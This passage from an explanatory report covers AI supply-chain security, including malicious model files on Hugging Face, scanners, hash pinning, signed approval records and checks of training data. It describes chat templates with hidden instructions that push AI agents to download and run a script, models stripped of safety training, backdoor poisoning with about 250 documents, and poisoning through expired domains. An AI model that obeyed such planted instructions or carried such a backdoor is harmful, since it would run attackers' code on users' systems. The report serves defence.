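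That scan covered 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. Ali and Case then ran four static scanners on the 41. ModelScan detected 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. ModelScan and PickleScan missed many because the models used functions missing from the scanners' lists or came in formats the scanners couldn't read. Ali and Case also tried 29 published ways to disguise files from scanners. ModelShield detected all 29, and none of the four scanners did.

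These percentages can't serve as a contest between ModelShield and the scanners, since the 41 models are the ones that ModelShield caught. Any that it missed are not in the count. The test set from the PickleBall study is fairer, because other people had already labelled the models:

| Tool | Method | Malicious models caught (of 84) | Harmless models stopped (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 75 | 16 |
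| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and other rules | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch's loader | Permitted functions | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Trial run | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield caught 47 of the 56 models that could have done harm in the right conditions, or 84%. Of the 37 models it missed, nine needed something that the test computer lacked. The other 28 did no harm when they ran. Most only printed a message or wrote a harmless file, a few were broken, and one contained no malicious code.

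A hub might still want to remove a model that merely prints a message, because its author has shown that the file can run commands. It would then also need a static scanner. Ali and Case also recommend using both methods, since a trial run can't detect code that stays inactive during the trial.

Finding the extra malicious models takes a lot of reviewers' time if they investigate every flag. Among the 10,000 models that Ali and Case examined with all the tools, ModelShield caught five of the eight malicious ones. The static scanners caught the other three, but their 565 flags included 560 models that ModelShield had not caught. At an hour per flag, reviewers would spend about 187 hours for each additional malicious model they found.

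There were no false alarms among 252 harmless models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small for a hub. By the rule for clean samples, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.2%, which would mean about 900 false alarms a month on some 76,000 new models.

### Who runs the check, and when

The kind of check and its timing are separate choices. Ali and Case used ModelShield to do trial runs of recent uploads, and a hub could do the same with every new file. A firm could also run a static scanner just before loading a model.

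The median time of 12.3 seconds per model understates the hub's work, because some models take up to five minutes and the mean is 17.8 seconds. At that mean, one machine can check about 4,856 models a day. Hugging Face gains roughly 2,500 models a day, but people also update the old ones. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million versions of models in 1.41 million repositories by April 2025, or 3.2 versions per repository. At that ratio, two machines could just about keep up with the new uploads, not counting the time to move files or the work of investigating alarms.

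A hub that checks models at upload can protect every later user, but it has to guess what computer and software they will have. A firm can run the trial on a copy of its own system, where malicious code aimed at such systems is more likely to act. If the firm adopts 60 models a year, the trials will take about 18 minutes of computing time in total.

A firm that checks a model when first loading it also benefits from what security researchers have learned since the upload. A file that passed a scan in March may match a pattern that researchers add in June. A hub would have to rescan its old files to give its users the same benefit. With ModelShield, one pass over 3.27 million repositories would take about 674 machine-days, which is practical a few times a year but not after every new pattern.

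A firm can make these checks hard to avoid by routing all downloads through its own proxy server. Cloudsmith's *Extend EPM policies to Hugging Face artifacts* describes a proxy that can hold back any model flagged by the hub's scanners or, much more strictly, admit only models from approved publishers. JFrog, which also sells a proxy, gives the example of a seemingly safe model on Hugging Face that was built to fetch a second, malicious model while it loaded. A proxy can block the second download even if the scan of the first file found nothing.

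Hugging Face offers large customers a simpler version. According to its *Network Security*, an administrator can block all content of a given type, everything from one organisation or a single repository, and can list exceptions. The administrator can still let staff read a blocked model's description, which helps them ask for an exception.

A proxy that relies on the hub's scans also repeats their mistakes. Protect AI had reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, about 3.7% of the repositories it had scanned. If a firm's 60 new models a year were typical, the proxy would hold back about two of them. One person could investigate both in a morning, so false alarms would be a minor nuisance for the firm, though they would overwhelm a hub. The firm still needs its own rules for loading models, because the proxy would let through whatever the scanners missed.

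An approved-publisher rule depends on the publishers' accounts being secure. Hugging Face's verified badges confirm which organisation owns an account, but not that anyone has audited its models. An attacker who takes over an approved account could get a malicious file past the proxy.

### A scan of the whole hub

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face. The five malicious models that Düzgün reported came from this scan. A full automated audit can find such rare cases, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

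All five were GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of the repositories used that format and held 2.56 petabytes of data. Downloading that much at one gigabyte per second would take about a month, so an outsider auditing every byte has to plan for moving the data as well as scanning it. The hub has a large advantage because it already stores the files.

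Malspark was looking for malicious GGUF files, so the figure of five is not a count of all the malicious models on Hugging Face. The attacks that ModelShield found were mostly in pickle files and related formats, and its main scan found about one malicious model per 2,560 uploads to Hugging Face. Ali and Case also cite MalHug, an earlier scanner that looked for suspicious code in model files and in the scripts that load datasets. It found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,750.

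If those rates applied to the whole hub, it would hold between 400 and 1,300 malicious models. This estimate is rough, because Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them and the two scanners may define "malicious" differently. It still shows that an audit with a narrow target can cover every item and miss most of the problem. Anyone who reads that a scan covered a whole inventory should ask what the scan could detect.

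Two of the five models carried a hidden Windows program that steals passwords and spies on the user. The other three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. In both cases, loading the file did no damage by itself. The attack worked only if a person or agent then ran a command, so a trial run that watches for harmful system calls during loading could easily have passed all five.

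The five models had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November. KIberblick reports that the two with the Windows program had been online only since 22 and 24 November, and that their uploader activated the attack on the day of the scan. The number of infected computers is unknown, and some of the downloads happened before the activation.

A periodic audit leaves a gap of this kind. If a hub audits everything once a month, a malicious model stays online for 15 days on average before the next audit, even if the audit catches every one. Ali and Case's findings suggest that such a model could be downloaded many times before then. One malicious model they describe had 108 downloads in three days, during which none of Hugging Face's scanners flagged it. They continued scanning new uploads until August and found 105 more malicious models, including one that already had 126 downloads when they caught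 it within an hour of its upload.

Many of those downloads may have come from automated programs, but it still matters that they came so soon. To prevent early downloads, a hub would have to keep each new file unavailable until the scan is finished. For most models, the trial run itself would add less than 36 seconds, which is a short delay for uploaders.

Removing a model from one site doesn't remove the copies on other sites or those people have already downloaded. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but on that day KIberblick found one of the files still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. A firm therefore needs a record of the models it has loaded, so that it can check whether they include any that are later reported as malicious.

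All five models were advertised as versions of well-known models with the usual restrictions removed. Most such versions are not malware, but they rarely come from the original developer, so the user has to trust whoever made the changes.

### When the user is the danger

The checks described so far protect people who want protection. But some people look for a model that lacks the safety training that makes models refuse harmful requests. They can skip any check on their own machine, and the model would probably pass one anyway, because a file without safeguards need not contain malicious code. A company can stop its staff from downloading such a model at work. For everyone else, only the site that hosts the model can refuse to supply it.

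In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July with tags advertising their lack of safeguards. The hub's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model that someone has only made more willing to answer. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another version without safeguards, by the same creator, stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it removed one and not others.

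Some models can do harm. In tests that Anthropic published in September, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request once its safeguards had been removed.

People disagree about how much a host can achieve by removing such models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for stripping out safeguards, argues that doing so merely makes a model answer questions and doesn't imply a harmful purpose. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the modified models to everyone. The answer depends largely on how many would-be attackers lack the skill to remove safeguards or wouldn't bother to look on another site. Stokel-Walker gives no estimate of that number, and one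 would be hard to obtain.

A host can find many of these models with little effort, because their creators label them. If it banned the labels, creators would probably stop using them. The host would then have to test how models behave, for example by sending each one a fixed set of harmful requests and counting the refusals. The creator of the remaining GLM-5.3 version claims the model refuses only 7.5% of such requests, so a test like this should identify it easily.

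However, the test measures whether a model will answer, not what the model is for. A company that tests its clients' defences may have a good reason to want a model that doesn't refuse. The host could require such users to prove who they are before downloading it, which is stricter than asking them to tick a box. The host has to apply any rule at upload, because it cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

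## Making sure that what is used is what was checked

A scan or review covers a model's files as they were at that moment. But people usually request a model by name, and its owner can replace the files behind that name. Suppose a firm scans a model repository on Monday, finds nothing wrong and adds its name to a list of approved models. On Wednesday the owner uploads a new version of one file, and on Friday one of the firm's servers downloads the model. The name is still on the list, but the server runs a file the firm has never checked. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

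Attackers can use the gap between checking and use. The uploader of two of the malicious models that Düzgün found rewrote their chat templates days after putting them online. The same gap exists when a programmer adds to a diff after a colleague has approved it, and in datasets made of web links, because the linked pages can change.

### Names that can move

A program that requests a model from Hugging Face without specifying a version gets the current contents of a branch called "main". Asking for version "v1.0.0" is not much safer, because the owner can move that label to other files. A commit identifier is safer because it is a hash that belongs to one saved state of the repository, and the owner can't reuse it for different contents. Asking for a particular commit is called pinning.

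A firm can enforce pinning automatically. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security mistakes, has a rule (*B615*) that flags any Hugging Face download that isn't pinned to a commit. An NVIDIA software library refuses by default to load a model that has no pinned version (*Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry*). But the pin has to cover every file. Miggo's *CVE-2026-47155* describes a flaw that let vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, load some parts of a model without applying the operator's pin.

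Even a short time between check and use can matter. Many companies run models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers and can check a request to start a program before accepting it. But KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, often downloads the model only after that check. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that a checker at the earlier stage has no access to the files. It could look up which version the model's name currently refers to, but the owner could still point the name to a different version before the download. For such downloads, only software that handles the files as they arrive can ensure that the files used are the ones checked.

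Even then, another program with access to the same storage could alter the files after the check but before they are loaded. Kliukovkin's design reduces this risk by giving the program that runs the model read-only access, but it still relies on any other program that shares the storage not to alter the files.

### A signed record for each set of contents

The remedy is to attach the approval to the model's contents instead of its name. The checker computes a hash of the model. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single character in a file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A model usually consists of many files, so the checker hashes each file, lists the results and hashes the list. The list has to include scripts and chat templates as well as weights.

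Next, the checker records the hash, who did the check and when, which test they used, and the result. The checker signs this record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Without signatures, an attacker who could write to the firm's database could add a false passing result.

The invented record below follows the *Verification summary* format from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of standards for showing where software came from. The format requires the checker, time, policy and result. The record adds the permitted setting and an expiry date.

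| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Artifact | email-sorter, version 3 |
| Hash of the file list | 9f2c…e471 |
| Checker | The firm's model-scanning service |
| Test | Trial run, rule set 41 |
| Time of check | 2 November 2026, 14:05 |
| Result | Passed |
| Permitted setting | Isolated server, repository's own scripts turned off |
| Valid until | 31 January 2027 |
| Signature | Made with the scanning service's key |

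When a server wants to load the model, its loader computes the hash of the files it has actually received. It loads them only if all of these conditions hold:

1. There is a record for that hash, and it names the model and version that the server requested.
2. The signature is valid, and the firm accepts that key for that checker.
3. The result is a pass, from a version of the test that the firm still accepts.
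4. The record permits the setting in which the model is about to run.
5. The record hasn't expired, and nobody has withdrawn the approval.

| Request for email-sorter, version 3 | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original files, 20 November | Load | All conditions hold |
| Owner has edited the chat template | Refuse | The new hash has no record |
| Original files, repository's scripts turned on | Refuse | The record doesn't permit this setting |
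| Original files, 10 February | Refuse | The record has expired |
| Record signed with the key of the team that builds the firm's website | Refuse | The firm doesn't accept that key for model scans |
| The loader can't reach the database of records | Refuse | It can't confirm the approval |

SLSA requires keys to be paired with checkers. If any trusted key could sign any record, someone who stole the website team's key could approve models.

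Engineers will be most tempted to relax the refusal in the last row, because it stops a good model from starting. Kliukovkin argues that the loader should refuse after any verification error, since an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise get a bad model accepted by deleting the signature stored next to it. Under this rule, the same attacker or an ordinary outage can prevent the firm's models from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this the right trade-off. A firm that can't tolerate such outages can keep verified copies of its essential models and their records on its own servers.

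### How long hashing takes

Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, measured how long hashing takes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing the 30 gigabytes of files for Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, took about one second. Hashing the 2,276 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, because the files no longer fitted in the server's memory and disk speed became the limit. Once the hash is known, verifying the signature takes about 6 milliseconds.

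Most of the delay disappears if the loader hashes the files while they download. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 gigabytes of data, about the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. The download took 37 minutes, and hashing during it added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing afterwards added about 20 minutes, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. The test used one machine with nearby storage, so the times will differ elsewhere, but hashing during the download will add little time wherever the processor can hash faster than the data arrives.

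The proposed refusal rule for KServe was still under review in July 2026, and its author, Kliukovkin, has an interest in its success. Similar gates for ordinary software have been in use for years.

### Gates and build records for software

Google's Binary Authorization controls which container images, programs packaged with everything they need to run, can be deployed on a company's servers. After an image passes a test, a person or an automated process signs its hash, which creates an attestation. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* explains that a company can require attestations from several signers, for example one for quality tests and one for security. When someone tries to deploy the image, Binary Authorization verifies the attestations instead of repeating the tests.

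The gate blocks deployment by tag, the container equivalent of a version label, because the image behind a tag can change. Google Cloud's *About container image digests* says that, for the same reason, scan results are valid only for the exact image scanned.

Companies can weaken the gate in several ways. In dry-run mode, the gate logs violations but lets every image through, which is useful for testing a new policy. Staff can bypass the gate in an emergency, which leaves an entry in the log. A company can also exempt every image in a folder, which lets anyone who can write to that folder run an unchecked image. An auditor should ask what share of deployments went through exemptions, emergency bypasses or dry runs.

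An attestation on an image also doesn't show that the image was built from the code people reviewed. Reviewers read source code, but servers run a compiled program, which someone could have built from different code. Block's *Kube policies BinauthZ closing the supply chain gap in Kubernetes*, which describes the payment company's own gate, notes that a signature confirms only that a trusted key signed the image. To confirm that the image came from approved code, the gate also needs a build record.

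SLSA calls this record provenance. The system that builds the program creates the record, which identifies the source code and the build process. A gate can use it to refuse any program that wasn't built from the company's main codebase. This stops an AI agent with access to a server from bypassing review by building and deploying its own unmerged changes.

### Signing models

In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, for signing models in any format. OpenSSF says the tool lists every file with its hash and makes one signature that covers the whole list. NVIDIA signs each model version in its NGC catalogue this way.

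Publishers have often neglected signatures because they had to keep private keys safe for years. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes, but fewer than 2% of its models use the feature, according to studies cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. The model-signing tool can remove the need to store keys by using Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft account, and receives a certificate valid for about 10 minutes. The publisher signs the model and can then discard the key.

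Sigstore also adds each signature to a public log whose entries nobody can change or remove. Users can check the log to confirm that they received the same version as everyone else, and publishers can watch it for signatures in their name that they did not make.

A firm doesn't have to wait for publishers to adopt any of this. It can hash an unsigned model, check it and sign its own record. Its servers can then reject any other version, although the firm still won't know for certain who made the original.

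### What a signature proves

A valid publisher's signature proves that the holder of a certain key or account signed these exact contents and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a criminal can put a valid signature on malware. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that a signature alone reveals nothing about what a model does or how its developers made it.

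A thief may also be able to sign a model in someone else's name. In 2023, researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. If signing depends on the same account, anyone who takes it over can produce a valid signature for a bad model. The public log would help the owner discover this only if the owner checks it.

The signature on an old version remains valid after a new version is released. If a publisher fixes a dangerous fault in version 4, an attacker who controls the storage can still supply version 3 with its genuine signature. The loader therefore has to verify that the signed version is the one the firm requested, and the firm has to stop requesting version 3.

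The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes that publishers also sign claims about a model's origin and later changes. Users would choose which claims to accept and could reduce their trust in anyone who signed a false one. Like random audits, the threat of losing trust would deter established companies more than anonymous uploaders.

A checker's signature has similar limits. It proves that the checker recorded a pass, but the pass is only as good as the test.

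### Compressed copies of signed models

Developers sign the original weights, but many people run a compressed copy that someone else made. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature wouldn't prove that the copy is a faithful conversion of the original.

In principle, a user could repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, the usual format for converted copies. None recorded enough about the conversion to meet the study's standard for repeating it exactly. GGUF has no field for some of this information, such as the settings used to build the conversion software.

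Those settings affect how the software rounds numbers, so two honest conversions of the same model can have different hashes. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. They could not recreate the most common type of file from the published information alone. When they added the right rounding setting and, for some models, the exact compression used for each part, they matched seven of the eight on ordinary PC processors. Most of these copies could therefore probably be reproduced if their makers published a few more details.

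Until they do, a firm can convert a checked original itself and record the hashes of both versions, or treat the downloaded copy as a new artifact and check it. Either way, it should test how the compressed copy behaves, because an attacker can design an original that behaves well until someone compresses it.

### When an approval should lapse

An approval recorded against a file's hash expires automatically when the contents change, because the new hash has no record. Other changes make the old approval unreliable without altering the files.

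| What has changed | How to find the approvals affected | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The contents | The new hash has no record | Checks of the changed files and of the model's behaviour |
| The scanner, or what people know about a flaw | Search the records by test version or by the component with the flaw | The scan |
| The setting | Compare the planned use with the permitted one | The judgement of whether the model suits the use |
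| Only the date | The expiry date has passed | Checks whose answers may be out of date |

A model that only sorts emails can do limited damage if it misbehaves. If a team connects the same model to an agent that can run commands, any hidden instructions in its chat template become much more dangerous. The model's hash stays the same, so the firm will notice the new use only if its records include the setting in which the model is permitted.

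Repeating a check because the last one is old is a crude rule, but it catches changes that nobody reported to the firm, such as a published flaw that it missed. The best interval depends on the kind of check. If a firm uses 100 models and a person spends an hour reviewing each one every 90 days, the reviews take about 400 hours a year. Repeating an automated trial run on all 100 takes about half an hour of computing time. The firm can therefore repeat the trial runs every week and ask people to review a model again only when something relevant has changed, or perhaps once a year.

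A gate that acts only at deployment can't enforce any of this on software that is already running. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a separate service that checks running software. It examines the images in use at least once every 24 hours and logs any with newly discovered vulnerabilities, invalid attestations or an upload date older than a chosen limit. It also catches images that the company deployed before it tightened its policy, or that staff deployed through the emergency bypass. The service doesn't stop the running software, so someone has to read the log and act on it.

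### Checking once and using many times

Recording results by hash saves most of the work when people use the same artifact repeatedly. If a service starts new copies of a model 1,000 times a day, repeating a trial run each time would take nearly five hours of computing time. Verifying a signed record takes about six seconds for all 1,000, plus the hashing, which can happen during the downloads. Several firms can also share one human review if their hashes match.

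A firm has to save each check result with the hash of the content, not with its web address. If it saves "passed" next to the address to speed up later loads, the content at that address can change and still be used without a new check.

Hashes work much better for listing approved files than for listing forbidden ones, because changing even one byte of a file changes its hash. A loader that accepts only approved hashes will refuse an approved file that an attacker has altered, but a loader that refuses only forbidden hashes will accept a forbidden file altered in the same way.

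### Withdrawing an approval

Sometimes a checker approves a model that later proves malicious. Marking its record as withdrawn prevents further loads but doesn't stop copies that are already running. The firm has to find those copies, so it needs a list of past uses. Each time the gate lets a model load, it can record the hash, the server, the time, the setting and the team responsible.

Without such a list, a public warning may not reach the people it concerns. Nguyen and colleagues found references to flagged models in more than 21,000 places in public code and in over 1,200 applications running on Hugging Face. A reference doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model. Nobody had a list of users to notify, and the researchers had to search for the models' names.

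A search by name or hash also misses artifacts made from the original. One flagged sentiment classifier appeared in 449 code repositories, and developers had trained 24 other models from it. Five of the repositories distributed container images that included the classifier. A new model or container image has its own hash, so a search for the original's hash won't find it. The gate's records therefore need to include what each artifact was made from. Maruseac (2025) suggests combining signed records of this kind to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset, if possible before anyone deploys them.

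### Keeping an inventory without inspecting it

A firm that checks artifacts only at first use can leave most of its inventory uninspected, but it should still record what it has. Each record needs only the artifact's hash, source, location, owner and any parent artifacts, and a program can collect most of this. A large server could hash 10,000 models averaging 10 gigabytes each in about a day, at the speed Meiklejohn and colleagues measured for the largest model.

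The inventory covers copies that the gate's log misses, such as models that teams installed before the gate existed or copied from one server to another. When a model proves malicious, the firm can search the inventory for that model's hash and any models derived from it, and contact the owners the same day. Without an inventory, someone has to search every server or ask every team, and teams often don't know which models their software contains.

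Comparing the inventory with the gate's log also shows whether the gate works. If a program lists the models in memory on every server and finds 140, but the gate has approved only 125 of them, the other 15 either were loaded before the gate existed or bypassed it. The firm can check those 15 first and find out how each was loaded.

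## Checking datasets before training

A bad record in a dataset is easier to remove than a malicious model, because anyone who holds the dataset can delete the record, while a firm has to find the model's copies and shut them down. But once a model has been trained on the record, deleting it from the dataset doesn't remove its effect on the model. Training changes the model's weights slightly after each batch of records. By the end, each record has had small effects on millions or billions of weights, mixed with the effects of all the other records, and nobody can separate them.

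The developer can then train a new model without the record, at the cost of another run, or keep training the old one and hope that the effect fades. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives some idea of how much it fades. When comments planted in public discussions to favour one side of a pair made up 0.1% of the training text, a very small model (65 million weights) preferred that side 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a model trained on clean text. Later training in following instructions removed about 60% of the shift, and more than 85% in models at least ten times as large. But a developer who doesn't know what was planted can't measure what remains.

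A dataset's point of use is training, so it should be checked before the training run. This holds even if the developer never releases the model. Staff may use an unreleased model to write or label data for the next one, which can pass on a fault in the dataset, and a fault found after training can waste the whole run. Google built its image generator Imagen on a dataset from LAION, a German non-profit. According to Fortune (2023), Google decided in 2022 not to make Imagen public after an audit of the dataset found pornographic images and racist slurs.

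### How few bad documents are enough

Very few records are enough to cause some faults. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many documents an attacker must plant in a language model's training text. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, and some of the smaller models got half or double that. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

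The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. In this case the behaviour was harmless, since the model just produced gibberish.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. These results suggest that adding clean text does little to dilute the poison, while a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant poisoned documents. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would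 make huge datasets hard to poison.

Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They trained a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Many firms that never train a model from scratch do fine-tune one, often on data from outside contractors, so they also need to check their datasets before training.

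According to Anthropic's summary of the study, it is unknown whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion weights or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives the later training that turns a model into a product. In a separate test, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. The study is good evidence that as few as 250 poisoned documents can be enough, but it doesn't show that a dataset with 200 is safe.

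### Why people can't find them by sampling

At 1,000 tokens per document, the training text for a model with 13 billion weights would contain roughly 250 million documents. If 250 of them are poisoned, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 3 million documents. At a minute each, that would take 25 person-years, and the sample would contain, on average, three of the 250.

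They would also have to recognise planted text when they found it. Gibberish is easy to spot, but a planted comment that praises one product over another looks like thousands of honest ones.

Developers therefore have to run automated filters over every record and reserve human review for sources and flagged records. A dataset has far fewer sources than records, and a person can find out who controls a website, whether strangers can edit it and how a supplier collected its data. If an attacker planted all 250 documents on one forum, a reviewer could remove them all by excluding the forum, without reading any. Timing also helps the defender because, as Anthropic points out, attackers have to commit to their documents first, and the developer can then inspect the data with whatever filters exist by that time.

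### A million flags at Amazon

Before Amazon trains a model on public web data, it checks the data against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. In a letter to the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) stated that the scan flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025. It removed them all before training and reported them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes such reports to the police. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the flagged items, or one in 251.

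Amazon chose to accept this many false alarms. A spokesperson quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) said that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything. Exact hash matching has no threshold, so the scan must have used perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar fingerprints.

That threshold was sensible for deleting records, because a developer with billions of images loses almost nothing by throwing out a million harmless ones. It was a bad choice for reporting, because investigators are expected to act on each report. NCMEC said it could do nothing with Amazon's reports, which contained almost no information about where the images came from. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) explains that Amazon had also filed the reports under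 "Generative AI". As a result, the press and politicians took them for six months as evidence of a surge in AI-generated images, although none of the reports concerned such an image.

Amazon has since withdrawn the 1,093,671 false reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of confirmed images where it had them. If a reviewer needs ten seconds per image, checking every flag before reporting would have taken about 3,050 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. A developer can delete flagged images without human review, but a person should confirm each flag before it is reported to anyone else. The developer should also store the source of every record, since a confirmed image is of little use to the police without its web address.

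The letter gives no detection rate, and a scan for known images can't find new ones. In a Bloomberg story carried by The Star, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic said they also search their training data for such material.

### Audits that came after the downloads

The best-known dataset audit came too late to stop developers from training on the data. LAION-5B, released in 2022, was a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION had filtered the dataset before releasing it, but the filters missed these images.

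LAION (2024) withdrew the dataset on the day of the report and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. To clean it, LAION compared hashes of its images with 16.2 million hashes of known abuse images and links from child-protection groups, along with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links without opening any of them. It could do this only because it had already hashed the whole dataset in early 2023 to protect users from poisoned images.

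LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links are probably dead. But the limit covers only images the groups already knew about, and exact hashes miss a known image that someone has resized. Thiel wrote, in a report quoted by 404 Media, that having a downloaded copy of LAION-5B in late 2023 "implies the possession of thousands of illegal images". Checking for such material just before training is too late, because the developer already has the images. The developer has to compare hashes before downloading anything, as LAION did.

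Nobody could recall the existing copies. LAION asked holders to delete them or clean them by removing every record missing from the new version. The two versions differ by tens of millions of links, most of them harmless, so comparing them doesn't reveal which few are illegal. LAION cannot find out who complied. Models trained on the old version also remain available. On Hugging Face, LAION's page for part of the cleaned dataset lists models "trained or fine-tuned" on it, including some whose files last changed in October 2023, ten months before the cleaned version existed. The list evidently goes by the dataset's name, so users can't tell from it which version a model was trained on.

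Later audits found similar problems. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a 2025 check of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. The check found nearly 680 images of minors that the centre knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful. A download site had offered the collection since June 2019. The images are no longer available there, but more than 250 academic works had already cited or used the dataset or a detector trained on it.

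In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) looked for personal information in CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image links released in April 2023. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, used software to pick out 3,770 possible résumés and cover letters, and read the ones that were still online. They matched 168 to real people with an online profile, which implies that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. They also found passports and credit cards, and estimated that the face-blurring tool had missed at least 100 million images. By then, people had downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets about 2.2 million times.

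A random sample would have served these datasets very differently:

| Dataset | Records | Bad records | Random records needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned text (invented) | 250 million | 250 | 3 million |
| LAION-5B | 5.8 billion | 1,008 confirmed links | 17 million |
| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | About 168,000 résumés | 230,000 |
| NudeNet | 700,000 | About 680 images | 3,100 |

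Checking a few thousand NudeNet images in 2019 would probably have revealed the problem six years before it was found. Comparing all 700,000 against a list of known hashes would have been better still, since nobody would have had to look at them. For LAION-5B, only a scan of the whole dataset had a realistic chance of finding the problem.

### Datasets made of links

LAION-5B and CommonPool contain links rather than images because the images would take up too much storage and raise copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original websites, so they may train on images that the datasets' makers never saw. If a website's owner lets its domain expire, anyone can buy it and put new images behind the old links.

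Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured the danger for ten such datasets. For $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. In a simulation on the researchers' own copy, replacing 1,000 of the 400 million images made a model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought some expired addresses, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched two of the datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

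The remedy is to publish a hash of each image with its link. The user's program hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. Six of the datasets now come with such hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added the comparison as an option to the most popular download program. Hashes only help if the program compares them. Two older datasets of faces already had hashes at the time of the study, but nearly all the programs people used to download the images ignored them.

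Rejecting images that don't match their original hashes discards a lot of data. Carlini and colleagues tested this on Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would remove two thirds of the dataset, mostly because websites had resized or re-saved the images. Perceptual hashes would keep more of these images, but an attacker can alter an image so that it still passes.

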